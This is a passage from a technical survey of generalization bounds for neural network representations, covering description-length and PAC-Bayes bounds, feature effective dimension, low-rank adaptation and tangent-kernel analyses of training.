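The bound in the 2024 paper has another factor of 2 in front. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) and *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi, 2025) restate the bound without it. The multiview paper also proves a similar bound for regression and covers several encoders that each see a different part of the input.

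A symmetric prior cannot treat training inputs and new inputs differently. The memorising encoder returns +1 for every training input from class A and 0 for every new one, and the prior must give the same probability to every arrangement of these values within the class. For n = 10,000 and two classes, specifying the actual arrangement takes at least 13,850 nats, so the bound is at least 166 points. An encoder that returns the correct class for both training and new inputs has an MDL of 0 and a bound of 2 points. The bound therefore distinguishes the two encoders without measuring how much information either one contains about the sample.

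The symmetry can also loosen the bound, because it covers all examples of a class. Suppose a deterministic encoder sends 99% of each class to one point and the other 1% to a second point. Identifying the exceptions takes about 0.056 nats per example. Since the MDL grows in proportion to n, the bound stays near 47 points however much data there is. This happens even with a frozen encoder, whose actual generalization gap shrinks as the sample grows.

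When the training error is close to zero, the Gaussian-mixture paper gives a tighter bound of roughly MDL/n, plus a small correction for differences in class frequencies between the two samples. In the same example, this bound is about 11 points instead of 47, but it doesn't shrink with more data either.

If features are continuous and deterministic, the MDL is infinite. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore use the MDL of a coarser encoder and add to the bound the difference ε between the two encoders' generalization gaps. The resulting bound is finite, and it is small if the features of each class form a few tight clusters that also contain the features of new inputs.

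### Any head or any encoder

The description-length bound depends on the encoder and holds for every head, while the bound of Bansal and colleagues for self-supervised features depends on the head and not on the encoder. The two results do not conflict, because they make different assumptions and limit different quantities.

If a frozen encoder gives each image distinct features, a sufficiently flexible head can memorise any labels, so a bound that holds for every head must be vacuous. For two classes and n = 10,000, the MDL is about 164,000 nats, which gives a bound of 570 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues can obtain a small bound with the same encoder because they count only the information that the trained head takes from the label noise.

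Their theorem requires that the encoder be trained without the labels, and it limits only the memorization gap. The description-length bound limits the whole generalization gap and allows joint training on labels. But its value depends on the features of new inputs, which the training data alone do not provide.

Bansal and colleagues' altered encoder returns zeros for all new images. This change doesn't affect their bound, but it makes the description-length bound vacuous, because training images and new images of the same class now have different features.

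### A training penalty based on the bound

Sefidgaran and colleagues turn the description length into a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss. Their encoder returns a Gaussian distribution over feature vectors for each input. The prior for each class is a mixture of several Gaussians. The penalty is the divergence from an input's distribution to the prior of its class. Training updates the encoder and the priors together, and moving averages keep the priors from following each batch too closely.

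The usual alternative is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which penalises distance from the same fixed Gaussian for every class. An intermediate version from the 2024 paper learns priors for each class. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder and data | No penalty | VIB | Class priors (2024) | Gaussian mixtures (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
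| Small convolutional network, USPS digits | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Small convolutional network, Intel scenes | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The mixture penalty gave the highest test accuracy in all five settings, 1.5 to 6.9 points above training without a penalty. The accuracy for each of the three regularized methods is the best test result over different penalty strengths, which favours them somewhat over training without one.

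The results are weak evidence for the bound. New inputs are not available during training, so the penalty covers only the training half of the MDL. An encoder that sends all training images of a class to one distribution and all new images elsewhere would incur no penalty, because the prior would match the training images. The moving averages are meant to partly replace the second sample, but they contain no information about new inputs. The penalty may help only because it encourages each class to cluster tightly.

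### Estimates for real networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether their information terms predict the generalization gap. They trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the architecture, batch size and weight decay, and estimated the terms at five layers of each network.

The sum of the two terms, minimised over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gap in loss. The feature term alone, averaged over layers, reached 0.85, so the encoder term added little to the ranking. It raised the Pearson correlation more, from 0.72 for the best feature measure to 0.85. This advantage disappeared when the noise added to the features was chosen in a different way, with the feature term alone reaching 0.85 and the best sum reaching 0.84.

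Training error, a much simpler quantity, correlated with the gap in error about as well as the sum of the information terms did. Its Pearson correlation was stronger (−0.88, compared with 0.76 for the sum), but its rank correlation was slightly weaker (−0.73, compared with 0.76).

A smaller experiment with 50 training points in the plane held the feature information roughly constant. The sum of the encoder and feature terms had a correlation of only 0.02 with the gap, because the encoder term was far larger and almost unrelated to the gap. Rescaling the encoder term to the same average size as the feature term raised the correlation to 0.41, slightly above the 0.38 for the feature term alone. This supports using both measurements as predictors, but the theorem adds the terms without rescaling.

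The estimated values are also too large to give a useful guarantee. For the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest test loss, the best split was at the second of the five layers, where the sum was 21,504. With 15,000 examples, the square root in the theorem is at least about 1, so the bound is practically vacuous even before including the constants. At the last of the five layers, the sum was 5.8 million, nearly all of it from the encoder.

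It is hard to say how close these estimates are to the true information. A direct estimate from 15,000 images can't exceed ln 15,000, or 9.6 nats, and one from five training samples can't exceed 1.6 nats. The estimates above instead average logarithms of probabilities, which gives an upper limit that can be far too high. Better estimates of I(φ;S) would need many more training runs, since each run produces only one encoder. Nadjahi and colleagues cite results showing that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension in general, and that no method can reliably confirm a mutual information of hundreds of bits from a realistic number of draws.

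### Training in a random subspace

Nadjahi and colleagues make the information term computable by restricting what training can change. For a network with D weights, they draw a random matrix Θ before training and write the weights as

$$w=\Theta w'.$$

Only the d numbers in w′ are trainable, and d is much smaller than D. Θ is independent of the data, so all the information about the sample has to be in w′. If each coordinate of w′ can take only a few values, the description length of w′ is an upper bound on this information, so there is no need to estimate the information itself.

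Suppose that d = 1,000 and each coordinate takes one of eight values, equally often. With the code that Nadjahi and colleagues use, the description takes 3,210 bits, including the list of values. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, Xu and Raginsky's theorem then limits the average gap to 14 points. Describing all 199,210 weights of their MNIST network in the same way would raise the limit to 186 points.

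They obtained non-vacuous bounds for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for suitable values of d the networks still performed well on test images. The bounds cover the weights of both the encoder and the head, so the same number of bits also limits I(φ;S). The count stays the same if the subspace is centred on pretrained weights instead of zero, as long as the pretraining data were independent of the sample.

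In effect, this is the same kind of counting as for the 8-bit heads on a frozen encoder. The information could be much smaller than the description, but that would not tighten the calculated bound.

This bound requires quantization because continuous weights computed deterministically from the sample can carry infinite information about it. Bu and colleagues instead measure the information about each example separately. This quantity is sometimes finite when the information about the whole sample is infinite, but the resulting bound can still be loose. For estimating the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian from 1,000 examples, the bound on the gap in squared error is about 0.045, while the actual gap is 0.002.

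Nadjahi and colleagues also prove a bound for weights that lie only near the subspace. This bound has an extra term, which is the weights' distance from the subspace multiplied by a limit on how fast the loss can change with the weights. They tested this by training a network with 1.8 million weights on 1,000 MNIST images, using a penalty that pulled the weights towards the subspace. A stronger penalty reduced both the generalization gap and the bound, but it also raised the training and test errors.

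## Bounds based on weights and on the geometry of learned features

Nadjahi and colleagues get a finite description length by restricting what training can change. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so a bound that covers all layers at once needs another basis for treating a network with millions of weights as simple. Researchers have tried using the size of the weights, the precision needed to specify them, and the number of directions each layer's features occupy.

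### Parameter counts and products of norms

The oldest bounds for whole networks are based on the number of parameters. A ReLU network with P weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most the order of PL log P, and Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit is close to the best possible. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that PL log P is 930 million for a fully connected network with 6 million weights, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. The corresponding bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of training images. That square root is about 125 here, and would have to be below 1 for the bound to be informative.

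Another family of bounds uses the size of the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms over all layers limits how far the output of a ReLU network can move when the input moves by one unit. In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound that grows with this product and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

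Ten layers of norm 2 give a factor of 1,024, which takes about a million times as many examples to offset. Twenty layers give a factor of about a million. The product is also a worst case, which an input reaches only if it enters every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. For the MNIST network above, Li and Xu computed a norm-based complexity of 3.1 × 10¹⁵, although the network's generalization gap was only 2 percentage points.

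### The PAC-Bayes inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound starts with a probability distribution over classifiers, the prior π, which someone chooses before seeing the sample. Training returns a second distribution, the posterior μ, which may depend on the sample in any way. Each prediction then uses a classifier drawn at random from μ. In the version that Li and Xu use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

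$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\mu}\left[R(f)-\hat R(f)\right]\le\frac54\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\pi)+\ln(J/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where J grows only with the logarithm of n and is 11 for n = 50,000. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If training ignores the data and returns the prior, KL is zero and the limit is 0.9 points for δ = 0.05.

If the prior π is uniform over M classifiers and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M, and the result is the union bound with slightly worse constants. With a non-uniform prior, the KL divergence for a posterior concentrated on a classifier f is ln(1/π(f)), which is small when f has high prior probability.

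A compressible network gets a small penalty if the prior probability of each network is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to describe it in a code chosen before training. The code can be chosen without knowing which network training will return. If a description of 10,000 bits reproduces a trained ResNet-18, the penalty is 6,931 nats, compared with 65 million for all its weights at 8 bits each, and the limit on the gap at n = 50,000 is 33 points.

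Weights that tolerate noise are compressible too. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform over some interval, and the network works equally well with any value in a particular quarter of it. A posterior that is uniform over that quarter adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the penalty in the bound. A weight whose value makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and add nothing. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used Gaussian distributions over the weights to compute non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks. For fine-tuning, the prior can be centred on the pretrained weights if the pretraining data were independent of the sample. The penalty is then small if the weights stay close to where they started.

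### A complexity for each trained network

In practice, people use one trained network and not a random draw from a distribution. Li and Xu handle this by taking as the posterior the prior restricted to a neighbourhood of the trained network f. Let B(f, ε) be the set of networks whose generalization gap differs from that of f by at most ε. The divergence is then ln(1/π(B(f, ε))), and replacing f with its neighbours changes the gap by at most ε. This gives

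$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\frac54\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}+\ln(J/\delta)}{2n}}\right\}.$$

The first logarithm is the *pointwise dimension* of f at resolution ε. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights with uniform priors. Ten of them must each lie in a particular quarter of their range, and the other 990 hardly matter. The pointwise dimension is then 10 ln 4, or about 14 nats. If all 1,000 weights had to be that precise, it would be about 1,386 nats. The bound holds for every network at once, like a uniform convergence bound, but its value depends on the network.

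Li and Xu prove that, without the confidence term, the largest value of the expression in braces over a class is at most twice the largest gap in that class. The bound can still be much too high for an individual network, because the gap may be zero while the dimension is positive. This is consistent with Gastpar and colleagues' proof that no such bound is tight everywhere.

The neighbourhood depends on unknown generalization gaps, so the rest of the theory uses a stricter distance based on the networks' outputs. The prior probability of a neighbourhood is still hard to compute. If the pointwise dimension is d, finding one member by random sampling takes about e^d draws. This is about a million draws for d = 14 and infeasible for d = 1,000.

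### Counting the directions that features use

To avoid sampling, Li and Xu use the layered structure of the network. Take two linear layers with trained weights W₁ and W₂, and change these weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The product then changes by

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1)-W_2W_1=(W_2+\Delta_2)\,\Delta_1+\Delta_2\,W_1.$$

Each term on the right contains the change to one layer. The change to the second layer acts on the features that the trained first layer produces. A similar decomposition is exact for any number of layers with nonlinearities between them, so it holds however far training has moved the weights, whereas a tangent-kernel analysis in the lazy regime requires them to stay near their initial values.

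A change to a layer's weights affects the output only by changing how the layer transforms its input features. If these features occupy few directions, weight changes along all other directions do not affect the output. The neighbourhood of weights that give similar outputs is then wide in most directions and has a large prior probability.

The *effective dimension* measures how many directions matter. Take the matrix formed by summing φφᵀ over the features φ of all n training inputs at a given layer, and multiply it by a factor for how strongly later layers can amplify changes. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be its eigenvalues, and let R be the scale of the weights. Direction k counts if λₖR² is at least nε²/2, and

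$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac12\sum_{k\ \text{counted}}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For example, if R²λₖ/(nε²) is 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 for the first four directions and lower for the rest, only the first three directions count and the effective dimension is 6.6, even if the layer has 512 neurons.

The effective dimension enters the bound twice for each layer. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs whose features occupy five directions, the outputs need 5 × 512 = 2,560 weights on those directions. Specifying the five directions takes another 5 × 507 = 2,535 numbers, because the prior cannot depend on the directions learned in training. If the earlier layers were frozen and independent of the sample, one could estimate the directions from other data and build the prior around them, which would remove most of the second contribution to the bound.

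Adding up the layers and leaving out constants and smaller terms gives

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_{l-1}+d_l)\,d_{\text{eff},l}},$$

where d_{l−1} and d_l are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer l. The theorem applies to losses between 0 and 1 that change gradually with the output, so for classification the left-hand side is a gap in a smoothed error rate.

For ten layers of width 512, each with effective dimension 5, the sum is 10 × 1,024 × 5 = 51,200. With n = 50,000 the bound is about 1.0, which is vacuous. An average effective dimension of 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.32.

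A useful network probably could not have an average of 0.5. Each counted direction adds at least (ln 4)/2, or 0.69, so some layers would need an effective dimension of zero. In a plain feedforward network, setting all the weights in such a layer to zero would change the outputs on the training inputs by less than ε in root mean square. At that resolution, the network cannot be distinguished from one that ignores its input. If each of the ten layers has one barely counted direction, the bound is 0.38.

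The norms of later layers now appear only inside a logarithm. If each of the ten layers has norm 2 and the features are otherwise unchanged, the 0.38 rises to 0.88, while the older bound grows by a factor of 1,024. Li and Xu also give an example with a single weight of 1, an input of e^t and about e^(4t) training examples. Ignoring constants, the norm-based bound is e^(−t) and theirs is √t·e^(−2t). For t = 3, these are 0.05 and 0.004.

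### What happened as networks grew

Li and Xu measured this complexity, which they call the Riemannian dimension, in two series of trained networks. The fully connected networks for MNIST had nine hidden layers. The first two were 2,048 neurons wide, and the width of the other seven varied from 64 to 4,096. The networks for CIFAR-10 were ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each series. A useful bound requires a value well below 1 in the last column.

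| Network | Weights | Generalization gap, points | Riemannian dimension | Square root of dimension over n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 2.1 | 64 million | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 2.1 | 48 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.5 | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 5.8 | 2.6 million | 7 |

The complexity mostly fell as the networks grew, while PL log P rose 23-fold in the first series and 40-fold in the second. The generalization gap also fell in the ResNets, but in the MNIST networks it varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a clear trend, so the complexity did not track it there.

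In the widest MNIST network, the features entering the later layers occupied between 12 and 59 of 4,096 directions. The early layers compressed much less, with features occupying 704 of 763 directions at the input and all 2,048 after the first hidden layer. After a short initial phase of training, the complexity fell by orders of magnitude. These measurements are good evidence that training compresses features, at least in the later layers.

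They are much weaker as guarantees, because every value in the last column is vacuous. For the smaller networks, the Riemannian dimension is even larger than the number of nats needed to store the weights directly. At 8 bits per weight, storing a ResNet-20 takes 1.5 million nats, while its Riemannian dimension is 8.8 million. The order is reversed for ResNet-110, whose weights take 9.6 million nats and whose dimension is 2.6 million.

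The ResNet figures also depend on two approximations. To save memory, Li and Xu computed the spectra from random projections of the features, mostly to an eighth of their original dimension. In ResNet-20, exactly an eighth of the directions count at all five listed depths. This is the most the projection allows, so the real numbers may be higher. In ResNet-110, no direction counts at four of the five depths. The calculation also treats the ResNets as plain feedforward networks, so these zeros suggest that the chosen ε is too coarse to distinguish the network from a constant one, rather than showing that the features have vanished.

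Li and Xu use products of spectral norms to estimate how strongly later layers amplify changes. They note that this gives a certified limit only if the product is large enough for the whole neighbourhood of the trained network.

### Features of inputs outside the sample

The effective dimension in these measurements comes from training features alone, but the unconditional theorem also requires the features of the whole population of inputs, so its version of the effective dimension cannot be computed from the training sample.

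The population matters because a network's features can behave differently outside the training sample. Suppose a network returns the features (1, 0) for all training inputs and (0, 1) for all others. The second feature is always zero in the sample, so the weights on it add nothing to the measured complexity, even though they determine every prediction on new inputs.

Li and Xu prove a second theorem that uses only observed features, under a condition that rules out such cases. In the directions that matter at resolution ε, the population's features may exceed the sample's by at most a constant factor. In all other directions, the population's features must be too small to matter at that resolution. It has to hold for every layer, every resolution and every setting of the weights up to a given size. Li and Xu leave open whether the condition follows from reasonable assumptions about how features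 are distributed, even for two-layer networks.

They suggest sample splitting as another route. Fresh unlabeled inputs might be enough for the feature spectrum, which does not involve the labels. One would still need a valid limit on the amplification by later layers.

### Sensitivity to the labels

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) treats the inputs as fixed and the labels as noisy numbers, and bounds the error on fresh labels for those same inputs. The bound therefore does not cover unseen inputs. Unlike the bounds for label-free encoders, it applies even when every layer is trained using the labels.

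The argument rests on stability. If replacing one label with a newly drawn one hardly changes the predictions, the network can't have fitted much of the noise. Near a local minimum of the training loss, calculus gives the rate at which each prediction changes with each label. For strongly log-concave noise, such as Gaussian noise, these rates limit how much the predictions vary between samples.

The resulting complexity is again an effective dimension, but its features are the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights. If G is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g of the training inputs and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the regularized training loss, then

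$$D=\mathrm{tr}\left[(H^{-1}G)^2\right].$$

For a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights, each eigenvalue μ of G adds (μ/(μ+λ))² to a total. If λ = 0.1 and G has two eigenvalues of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, the total is about 1.75, although the model has 1,002 parameters. A tangent-kernel analysis uses the same sum with gradients at the initial weights. Kharel and colleagues used gradients at the trained weights and found that the sum was much lower.

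For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expected gap in half the squared error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2\,\hat L\,D}{n}}+\frac{2\sigma^2D}{n},$$

where L̂ is the expected training loss and D now stands for its expected value. Ordinary linear regression provides a check. With ten features, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, D is 10 and L̂ is 0.495, so the bound is 0.22. The exact gap is 0.01. The bound is therefore about 20 times too large even in this easy case, but it is still below the smallest possible loss on new labels, 0.5.

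Kharel and colleagues also show that D is small if the gradients fall into a few tight clusters and the curvature of the loss is limited. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, inputs that activate the same neurons share a formula for the gradient, so the number of activation patterns in the data can replace the number of clusters. In one experiment with 2,048 inputs, the number of patterns was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, 51,712. But each input has only one pattern, so there could not have been more than 2,048, and comparing the number of patterns with the number of inputs is more informative.

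The theorem requires the trained predictions to respond regularly to changes in the labels. This condition may fail if a small label change sends training to a different minimum. Kharel and colleagues say that the argument doesn't carry over directly to new random inputs and doesn't capture solutions that depend on the whole course of training.

### The dimension of a trained network's embeddings

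Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, do consider new inputs. They look at the features, or embeddings, at one layer of a network that is already trained. If the embeddings lie near a surface of low dimension d, a sample of them gives a good picture of the whole distribution. The main term of their bound is

$$\bar L\,C\,n^{-1/d},$$

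where L̄ measures how strongly the rest of the network and the ideal predictor amplify differences between embeddings, and C is a constant that depends on the data. Another term accounts for label noise and for information that the embeddings have lost. For n = 50,000, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.11 for d = 5 and 0.34 for d = 10. Halving it takes 32 times as many examples for d = 5 and 1,024 times as many for d = 10.

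The theorem holds for "any fixed predictor", but a trained network depends on its training sample. Yu and colleagues take the embeddings from held-out data because training embeddings would violate the independence assumption. In their experiments, however, they compute the empirical error in the same formula on the training set.

A contrived network shows that this substitution is invalid. Suppose a two-class network returns the right class for every training input and the wrong class for every other input. On held-out data, its outputs take only two values, so their dimension is as low as it can be. The true label is always the opposite of the output, so the label-noise term is zero. With the training error in the formula, the bound approaches zero as n grows, while the true error is 100%.

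The theorem is valid when the error is measured on held-out data, but Hoeffding's inequality already covers that case without the dimension. The theorem therefore adds little as a guarantee for a trained network's error rate.

The correlations Yu and colleagues report do not depend on the theorem. Across classes and five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a lower dimension of the final embeddings correlated with a smaller generalization gap. For larger pretrained models, it correlated with better test performance, which is a different quantity from the gap. When they narrowed one layer of a six-layer network from 100 neurons to 10, the dimension fell, but the upper bound on the network's sensitivity rose and the gap did not consistently shrink.

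### Low-rank updates inside a frozen network

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune large models and lies between a frozen encoder and joint training. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + T, where the update T is a product of two thin matrices. If only one layer is adapted, the features h entering it are those of a frozen encoder. The weights of later layers are also frozen, but the features they compute change because their inputs change.

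In *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for every update whose trace norm, the sum of its singular values, is at most D. This is a natural limit for LoRA, because weight decay on the two thin matrices amounts to a penalty on the trace norm of their product. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,s\,D}{n}\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h_i^{\top}\Big\|+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

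Each σᵢ is a vector of coin flips (+1 or −1), one for each output of the adapted layer, and the double bars denote the spectral norm. The factor s limits how much a change in the adapted layer's output can affect the later layers and the loss. The formula extends the coin-flip argument for linear heads from a weight vector to a weight matrix, and it does not directly include the number of frozen weights.

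This bound is tighter when the features are spread out. With 512 inputs and outputs, features of length 1, s = D = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 29 points if all the features point in one direction. It falls to about 2.5 points if they spread evenly over all 512 directions, because an update of limited size can then affect only a small part of each feature vector. The second term is 1.8 points in both cases. Li and Xu's complexity is instead lower when the features occupy fewer directions, because it counts directions rather than limiting the size of an update. Whether compressed features improve a guarantee therefore depends on what the bound holds fixed.

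The factor s can bring back the problem of norm products. If ten frozen layers of norm 2 follow the adapted one, the simplest estimate of s is 1,024 times the sensitivity of the loss. When several layers are adapted, the features entering the later ones also depend on the earlier updates. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues account for this with an amplification factor. If each layer's coupling constant is 1, their recursion gives a factor of 1.6 for two layers and 2.0 for three.

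The bound requires all the frozen parts to be independent of the labelled sample. In experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested what rank the low-rank updates need, not the generalization bound. They trained a classification head and froze it before fitting the updates. If they trained the head on the same labelled examples, the bound would not apply as it stands, because the frozen head would depend on the sample.

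## Analyses of the training process

The bounds so far apply to a finished network or a set of possible networks. Another approach is to analyze gradient descent step by step to determine which network it reaches. This is easiest when the network's features barely change, because training is then ordinary regression on fixed features, even though every weight is trainable.

### Linearizing a network

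Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w, and let w₀ be the weights at the start of training. For small changes of the weights, the output is approximately

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) contains one number per weight, which says how fast the output for x changes with that weight. These numbers depend on x and w₀ but not on w. The linearized network is therefore a linear head on fixed features, with as many features as the network has weights. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such feature vectors:

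$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0).$$

A small training step on x′ moves the output for x in proportion to K(x, x′). For squared loss, the vector u of all n training outputs follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac1n K_{SS}\,(u-y),$$

where K_SS holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs and y holds the labels. Along an eigenvector of K_SS with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as e^(−λt/n). With n = 100 and eigenvalues of 100 and 1, 5% of the first error is left at t = 3, but 97% of the second. At the end of training, the outputs on a set Q of test inputs have changed by

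$$K_{QS}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,\big(y-u(0)\big).$$

Everything in this formula except y is known before training starts.

If w₀ is random, or comes from pretraining on other data, the features ∇f(x; w₀) are independent of the labelled sample. The guarantees for frozen encoders then also apply when all layers are trained, as long as the network stays close to its linearization. In the norm bound for linear heads, B becomes the distance the weights move from w₀. But the lower bounds on the number of examples that kernel methods need also apply.

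### The scale of the output

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traces this behaviour to the scale of the network's output. For example, a model with one weight w and output α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and is trained to output 1. With α = 30, w only has to grow to 1.017 and the gradient 2αw changes by 1.7%, so the model is in the lazy regime. With α = 0.1, w has to grow to 3.3 and the gradient more than triples, which puts the model outside that regime.

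For a general model h with initial weights w₀, Chizat and colleagues derive the criterion

$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\ll1,$$

where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example, κ is 1/(2α), which is 0.017 for α = 30 and 5 for α = 0.1. They also prove that if the initial output is zero and the training time is fixed, the weights move by at most the order of 1/α, and the outputs of the network and its linearization differ by the same order.

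Simon and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with these two multipliers. A "student" network with 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss fell. The original experiment varied the size of the initial weights instead, which has the same effect because doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four. With 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, the student's test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearized model.

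Chizat and colleagues also trained widened image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with α = 10⁷.

| Network | Training accuracy, % | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The linearized networks had no generalization gap, but they were much worse classifiers. This is partly because their kernels have many tiny eigenvalues, which slowed optimization so much that the networks did not fit even the training images. The table doesn't show how they would have done if they had. Linear methods on other fixed features reached 82% to 84%. I conclude that the lazy regime does not describe how these standard networks reach 90%, but not that fixed features are limited to 60%.

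### Fine-tuning that stays close to the fixed-feature case

The first factor of κ is the initial error, so a network that starts close to the right answers, as networks often do in fine-tuning, can also be lazy. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ask why fine-tuning a hundred million weights on a few dozen examples does not cause overfitting. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the output by about the gradient times the weight change, and the gradients stay close to their initial values.

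Malladi and colleagues compare two ways of classifying film reviews. The standard way puts a new head on the encoder. The other adds an unfinished sentence such as "It was" to the review and compares the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to "great" and "terrible". This second task resembles pretraining, and they assume that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it perfectly. Under this assumption, they prove that fine-tuning can show kernel behaviour. A random new head can't meet the assumption, because its initial errors are large however good the encoder is.

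In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt, and when it did, it often described the course of fine-tuning too. It performed poorly with a new head, even though that head was first fitted as a linear probe. Small initial errors are therefore apparently not enough for the kernel to perform well.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Early in training, Adam roughly follows the signs of the gradients, and Malladi and colleagues derive a modified kernel for this phase. They cite Littwin and Yang's result that later in training, when batches are large, no kernel describes Adam in general.

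Newer work mostly relies on a weaker property. Ren and Sutherland adapt the earlier one-step formula to the outputs of a language model. After a small training step on one prompt, the change in another prompt's log-probabilities depends on the error on the first prompt and on K, the tangent kernel at the current weights. This holds in any regime, but describing many steps requires knowing how K changes. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed experimentally that the *relative* influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

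If all the entries of K doubled, training would follow the same path at twice the speed, and kernel regression would still predict the final outputs correctly. But relative influence can stay roughly stable while K changes in other ways, so this stability does not justify the regression formula. It is more useful for explaining which prompts affect each other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this analysis to fine-tuning on human preferences and by reinforcement learning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to language models that refuse harmless requests, but analyzes only the first token of the answer.

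One can also linearize a network around its final weights. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report that kernel regression with a trained network's tangent kernel often matches or beats the network. In that sense, a trained network is close to a head on fixed features. But those features were learned from the labels, so the guarantees for encoders independent of the labels do not apply.

### Solvable models with moving features

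A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity in between. It can represent only linear functions, but its weights interact as they do in other deep networks. The smallest case has two weights a and b, which start out equal, and learns to multiply its input by σ. Let s = ab. If inputs have variance 1, gradient descent with very small steps gives

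$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(\sigma-s),$$

whereas a single trainable weight s would follow ds/dt = σ − s.

Suppose a task has a strong component with σ = 4 and a weak one with σ = 1. Starting from zero, a one-layer network learns half of each by t = 0.69. A two-layer network that starts at s = 0.001 learns half of the strong component by t = 1.04 and half of the weak one by t = 3.45. At t = 2, the two-layer network has learned nearly all of the strong component and 5% of the weak one. If the weak component is noise, stopping at t = 2 keeps the network from learning most of it.

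Saxe and colleagues solved the general case with matrices in 2014. The solution predicts when the network learns each component and at what strength. It assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, initial weights aligned with the task, and infinitely small steps. Simon and colleagues point to similar behaviour in nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions first, but the exact formulas don't carry over.

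For nonlinear networks, the usual simplification is to assume infinite width. Whether the features change during training then depends on how the output layer is scaled. Suppose a hidden layer has 10,000 neurons and the output has to change by 1. If the network divides the sum of the neurons' contributions by √10,000 = 100, each contribution only has to change by 0.01. This change goes to zero as the width grows, so the features freeze. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width, and the features keep changing.

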